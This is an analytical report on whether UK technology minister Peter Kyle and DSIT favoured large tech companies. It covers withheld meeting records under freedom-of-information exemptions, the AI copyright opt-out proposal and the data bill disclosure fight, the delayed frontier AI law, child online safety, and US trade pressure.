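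Almost nothing in the transcript suggests that Kyle favoured OpenAI. He did not ask about the company, its competitors, copyright or AI regulation. ChatGPT's answer on small businesses did list data protection law as an obstacle and recommend subsidies, which would suit companies that sell AI, but these are common suggestions and there is no sign that Kyle acted on them. His public praise is slightly better evidence, because the minister responsible for AI gave OpenAI a free endorsement by telling a reporter that ChatGPT is "fantastically good", but many people who used the product said the same. The department's memorandum with OpenAI, signed four months after the records were released, needs to be judged separately.

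### What DSIT withheld about company meetings

DSIT had fewer reasons to withhold the ChatGPT transcript than its records of meetings with companies. No official had given Kyle confidential advice in it and no company had shared its investment plans. For the meetings, DSIT relied mainly on three exemptions:

| Exemption | What it protects | How DSIT used it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy formulation (section 35) | Information about policy that the government is making or developing | Records of meetings with technology companies and the CMA, because AI policy was still changing |
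| Conduct of public affairs (section 36) | Frank advice and discussion that section 35 does not cover, if a "qualified person" reasonably believes that release would inhibit it | Officials' advice and companies' views about the Amazon meetings |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, and information whose release would probably harm a business or the public body itself | Sensitive details that companies had shared with the department |

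All three exemptions are "qualified", which means that even when one applies, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Other exemptions, such as the one for information from the security services, do not require this comparison.

When weighing whether to disclose information, DSIT mainly argued that ministers, officials and companies need a "safe space". In its October 2024 response to the request about Amazon, it argued that new ministers could not prepare properly for meetings if officials feared that their briefings would become public. It added that companies would be less open about sensitive matters, including those "where they may require additional government support". In June 2025, replying to a request about meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the CMA, DSIT also warned of a "chilling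 effect" on new ideas and of the public misreading unfinished plans.

Parts of this are reasonable. A company may not discuss where it plans to build a data centre if its competitors can read about it a month later, and officials do write more bluntly in private. But critics want to know what companies ask the government for. Democracy for Sale complained that officials had "heavily redacted" many of the documents behind its investigation and promised to keep challenging the secrecy. In its June 2025 reply, DSIT accepted that disclosure can help to expose misconduct, but decided that the likely harm to business and to future negotiations mattered more.

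The safe space argument does not always succeed. In a 2026 case described in Solicitors Journal's *Williams v FCDO*, a tribunal ordered the Foreign Office to release parts of a briefing for David Cameron's 2013 visit to China as prime minister, because the department's warnings about a chilling effect were not specific enough. But the meetings DSIT was protecting were less than four months old when it refused, so its case for secrecy was stronger then than it would be years later.

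In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Information Commissioner decided on 5 December 2025 that DSIT could withhold the remaining information in the Amazon records under the exemptions for the conduct of public affairs and commercial interests. The requester did not contest a further exemption for personal data. The decision came more than a year after the request, when Kyle had left the department. It did not settle whether Amazon had received special treatment.

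A parallel complaint about the Treasury's records of the same £8 billion investment ended in much the same way in January 2026. After its first refusal, the Treasury released more information twice, once when it reviewed its own decision and again during the Commissioner's investigation. In the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), the Commissioner allowed the Treasury to withhold the rest under the exemptions for policy formulation and commercial interests, but found that it had broken the law by replying late.

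## Objections over copyright and safety

Critics' most serious charge against Kyle was that technology companies' access to him changed government policy. Their main evidence was a copyright proposal that the government put out for consultation on 17 December 2024.

### The opt-out proposal

Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images and recordings to train AI models. To make those copies in the UK, they need a licence from each copyright owner unless a legal exception applies. The UK's exception for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research.

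The government's preferred option was a new copyright exception for any purpose, including commercial AI training. Developers would need lawful access to a work, for example through a paid subscription or because it was free to read online. They could then copy it unless the owner had opted out in a form that software can read. Many websites already do something similar with a file named robots.txt, which lists the pages web crawlers should not visit.

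Under the proposed opt-out, creators who did nothing would have lost control over AI training on their work in the UK. Dinenage compared this to letting burglars into a house "unless there's a big sign on your front door" (Maher, *‘Unsustainable status quo’*, 2025). Onwurah was more open to an opt-out. She was confident that someone could make the technology work, but said the government had not explained how. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, said the plan "read like a wishlist from big tech".

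The companies' own answers to the consultation support him only in part. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the support for each of the four options:

| Option | Share of responses in favour | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | A mix of creative, academic and technology organisations |
| Stronger copyright, with a licence required in all cases | 81% | UK Music, the Publishers Association, the News Media Association |
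| Broad exception without an opt-out | The lowest of the four (no figure given) | OpenAI, Anthropic, the Startup Coalition |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | Google (with changes), some members of techUK |

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the broad exception. OpenAI argued that an opt-out would be "similar in practice" to no change, but with extra costs for developers. Google was much closer to the government, recommending an opt-out system and a separate exception for commercial research. The government had rejected the broad exception from the start because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, it was "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors". The proposal therefore resembled Google's recommendation and was OpenAI's second choice at best, although it would have given every developer more freedom than existing law.

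The companies sent these answers after the government had named its preference, so the answers are evidence of how well the proposal suited the companies, not of where it came from. The idea predates Kyle's time in office. The previous government had proposed a commercial data mining exception and abandoned it after intense lobbying by the creative industries, according to Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*. The EU already had an exception with an opt-out, and officials saw alignment with EU law as an advantage. They also had an economic motive, since the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the current rules as "potentially limiting growth". Fear of retaliation by Donald Trump explains little, because he returned to office five weeks after the consultation opened.

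### Whom ministers heard on copyright

The government heard from rights holders before it named its preferred option. According to DSIT, the junior ministers Feryal Clark and Chris Bryant held two roundtables on AI and copyright on 17 September 2024. Twelve organisations attended the technology roundtable, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Fourteen attended the one for rights holders, including UK Music, the Publishers Association, the actors' union Equity and the National Union of Journalists. (DSIT's entry for Bryant lists OpenAI with the rights holders, almost certainly by mistake, because Clark's lists it with the technology companies.) The technology group was itself mixed, since it included RELX, which publishes academic journals.

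These roundtables are good evidence that DSIT did not shut rights holders out, but weaker evidence about Kyle, who attended neither. He held his own roundtable with the creative industries in March 2025, after the consultation had closed on 25 February. He had already discussed AI regulation with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at the August 2024 roundtable. He could still have changed his mind in March, but by then the creative industries were arguing against a published preference.

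Onwurah told the House of Commons hearing that her committee and Dinenage's had invited Google and OpenAI to a joint public session on copyright, and that both companies declined because the consultation was still open. The Guardian reported that Kyle met executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in February, also before the consultation closed. Those meetings may have had nothing to do with copyright, but the companies were evidently willing to talk to the minister in private while the consultation was open.

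### The fight over the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament at the same time. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had used. Without this information, an author may never find out that a company copied a book, and so may be unable to ask for payment or sue. Kidron told peers that Silicon Valley had persuaded the government to redefine theft instead of making companies pay for what they had taken. Elton John called the government "absolute losers", as Horten recounted in *Copyright wars 3.0* (2025).

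Ministers moved to block the amendment on 14 May 2025. The Commons rejected it because it would cost public money, a formal ground that peers by convention do not dispute. The Lords responded with new versions, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth until June.

Baroness (Maggie) Jones, DSIT's minister in the Lords, replied that the government could not settle transparency separately from licensing, enforcement and technical standards, and should finish studying the consultation responses first. She had a point, since the government's preferred option already included transparency measures and the two sides disagreed mainly about timing and detail. But Kidron's amendment would have given ministers time to work out the detail in later regulations.

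The critics' case on copyright is stronger for the data bill than for the opt-out, because the government's position on disclosure was closer to what the companies wanted. Google warned against "excessive transparency requirements". OpenAI wanted any duty to be "high level", arguing that more transparency would "intensify rightsholders' demands for mass data licensing". It expected that copyright owners who knew more would ask to be paid.

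The government also had trade reasons to resist, so the evidence is not conclusive. The vote of 14 May came a week after the UK and the US had agreed to reduce some tariffs, and Starmer was pursuing a further deal on technology. A new duty falling mostly on American companies would have been badly timed. No published record shows whether ministers were thinking of the companies, the trade talks or, as Jones said, the need for a complete policy.

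The Act became law in June 2025 without a disclosure duty. As a compromise, the government agreed to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026).

### The change of position in 2026

Ministers began preparing concessions in spring 2025, after protests by Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists. In the March 2026 report, the government wrote that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Its consultation had received 11,520 responses, but many people used template letters from campaign groups, so the 81% support for stronger copyright reflects how well creators organised rather than public opinion.

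The government also admitted that it did not know whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to the UK. Ministers had backed the opt-out partly to promote growth, but 15 months later they could not show that it would produce any. This suggests that they had put too much faith in the economic argument, which the companies were also making. OpenAI, for example, had told the consultation that AI businesses needed legal certainty before investing "billions of pounds".

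Rights holders did not get what they wanted either. The government proposed work on "best practice" instead of a disclosure duty, and decided not to extend UK copyright law to models that companies train abroad. It ruled out the broad exception for now but left open a narrower one, such as one for scientific research.

Existing law therefore stays in place. In principle it favours creators, but whether it applies depends on where the copying happens, and the large AI companies said they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the US. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a court held that importing a model trained abroad could infringe UK copyright only if the model contained copies of the works. The judge found no such copies in the model at issue, and the ruling was under appeal when the government reported. This arrangement is much easier for the largest developers than for small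 British ones, which may be unable to afford training abroad. The outcome is hard to read as a favour to big tech, since the companies had asked for something else, but it does them little harm.

The government's position has changed little since. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering such a duty and would change copyright law only if confident that the changes were workable.

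Burnham's reorganisation has made it less clear who will decide policy on AI and copyright. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. On 13 October Dinenage had to ask the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. In the same letter, published as *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces that the government had planned for the summer.

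### The law on powerful AI models

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, mentioned the aim but included no bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would come within the next year and make the developers' voluntary safety commitments binding. Those commitments included letting the government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

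The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that would cover copyright too. He left DSIT without introducing either version.

The delay suited AI developers, which remained free to decide what to test and disclose. They had many chances to argue for it, including through Hassabis's offer to act as a "sense check" on legislation. But Kyle also heard from people who wanted stricter rules. In his first three months he twice met Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns that advanced AI could escape human control. His August 2024 roundtable on regulation included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which studies extreme risks. No published document records a company asking Kyle to postpone the bill.

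American policy better fits the timing of the AI Safety Institute's change of name. On 11 February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned governments against regulating AI too heavily, and the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and child abuse images, and would not work on freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the renamed body no longer covered bias in AI systems.

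DSIT announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day, which made the renaming look like part of a friendlier policy towards industry. The institute's work changed less than this suggested, because it had covered the risks of weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning. Dropping free speech and bias from that work did more to avoid a quarrel with Washington than to help Anthropic, whose models the institute continued to test.

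The government's position was still open in late 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons business committee in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In it he did not promise a bill, and he referred MPs to an article he had written for The Times. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported in December that Burnham had warned AI could develop faster than humans can control it. If ministers now take that risk seriously, the two lost years are harder to defend, whatever caused them.

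### Children's safety online

Critics also thought Kyle was too soft on social media companies. Josh MacAlister, then a Labour backbencher, wanted to raise the age at which children can agree to companies using their data from 13 to 16. This would have restricted the personalised feeds that keep young teenagers on their phones. By the time MPs debated his bill in March 2025, it mostly provided for official guidance and further study. The Guardian reported that Kyle was involved in weakening it.

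Ian Russell, who chairs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, wrote to Starmer in January 2025 that the UK was going backwards on online safety. His daughter Molly died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online.

DSIT replied to such criticism that it was putting new safety laws into force and meeting campaigners. Both claims were true. Platforms had to start protecting users from illegal content in March 2025 and children from other harmful material in July. Besides the bereaved families Kyle met, Baroness Jones met eight organisations together in September 2024, including the NSPCC, the Samaritans and the Internet Watch Foundation. But the Conservatives had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and Ofcom enforces it, so putting it into force does not show that Kyle was willing to ask more of the companies.

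Caution is a reasonable alternative explanation for MacAlister's defeat. The Act's main protections for children had not yet taken effect, and ministers often prefer to see how one law works before passing another. The government later planned to ban under-16s from social media, which went further than MacAlister had proposed. Kyle had left the department by then, so the plan is better evidence of Labour's direction than of his views.

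### Pressure from Washington

Jess Phillips, safeguarding minister at the Home Office until she resigned in May 2026, gave the most direct account of why ministers hesitated. In PoliticsHome's *Big Tech Firms Are "Winning In A Big Way" On Online Safety* (2026), she described the Home Office as "hawkish as hell about tech companies" but said Downing Street and DSIT were nervous about being too aggressive. She said someone had told her to her face that the Americans would "just put trade levies on us" if the UK acted against the companies.

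Phillips was in government throughout Kyle's time at DSIT and was describing conversations she had taken part in. But she did not say who made the remark or when, and it may date from Liz Kendall's first months at the department, when Phillips was also in office. She had resigned in protest at slow progress on online safety, which gave her a reason to emphasise other people's timidity. Even so, her account is better evidence of motive than any count of meetings.

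Other sources make the fear plausible. In July 2025 Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington, said the UK could regulate technology in a "friendly way", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). Later that month he advised Starmer to use Trump's visit to Scotland to lobby for a technology agreement, as Cole reported in *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (2026). Mandelson still held shares in the lobbying company Global Counsel at the time. The New Statesman (2025) described the technology deal as the only part of the trade talks that could advance Labour's agenda rather than just limit damage.

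The two countries reached that agreement in September 2025, alongside £31 billion of promised investment from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), talks restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on online safety rules and the UK's tax on large digital companies. The US also threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

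In September 2026, American officials called British officials to a private meeting at the US embassy and criticised the Online Safety Act and the planned social media ban for under-16s, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026). Two months earlier, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats had tried to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, PoliticsHome reported in *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

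Fear of tariffs and industry influence partly overlap as explanations, because the US government was defending the interests of American companies, which lobby in Washington as well as London. A British minister could therefore give way to these companies without being close to any of them. This is important to the case against Kyle, because he may have made the same decisions even if he had met the companies half as often.

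The government did not always give way to technology companies. It dropped the copyright exception in March 2026, a month after the technology talks restarted. In June, Starmer gave technology companies until September to stop children from taking and receiving naked pictures on their phones, and threatened new powers to fine or prosecute companies that refused. Google and Apple, whose software runs almost every smartphone, were best placed to comply.
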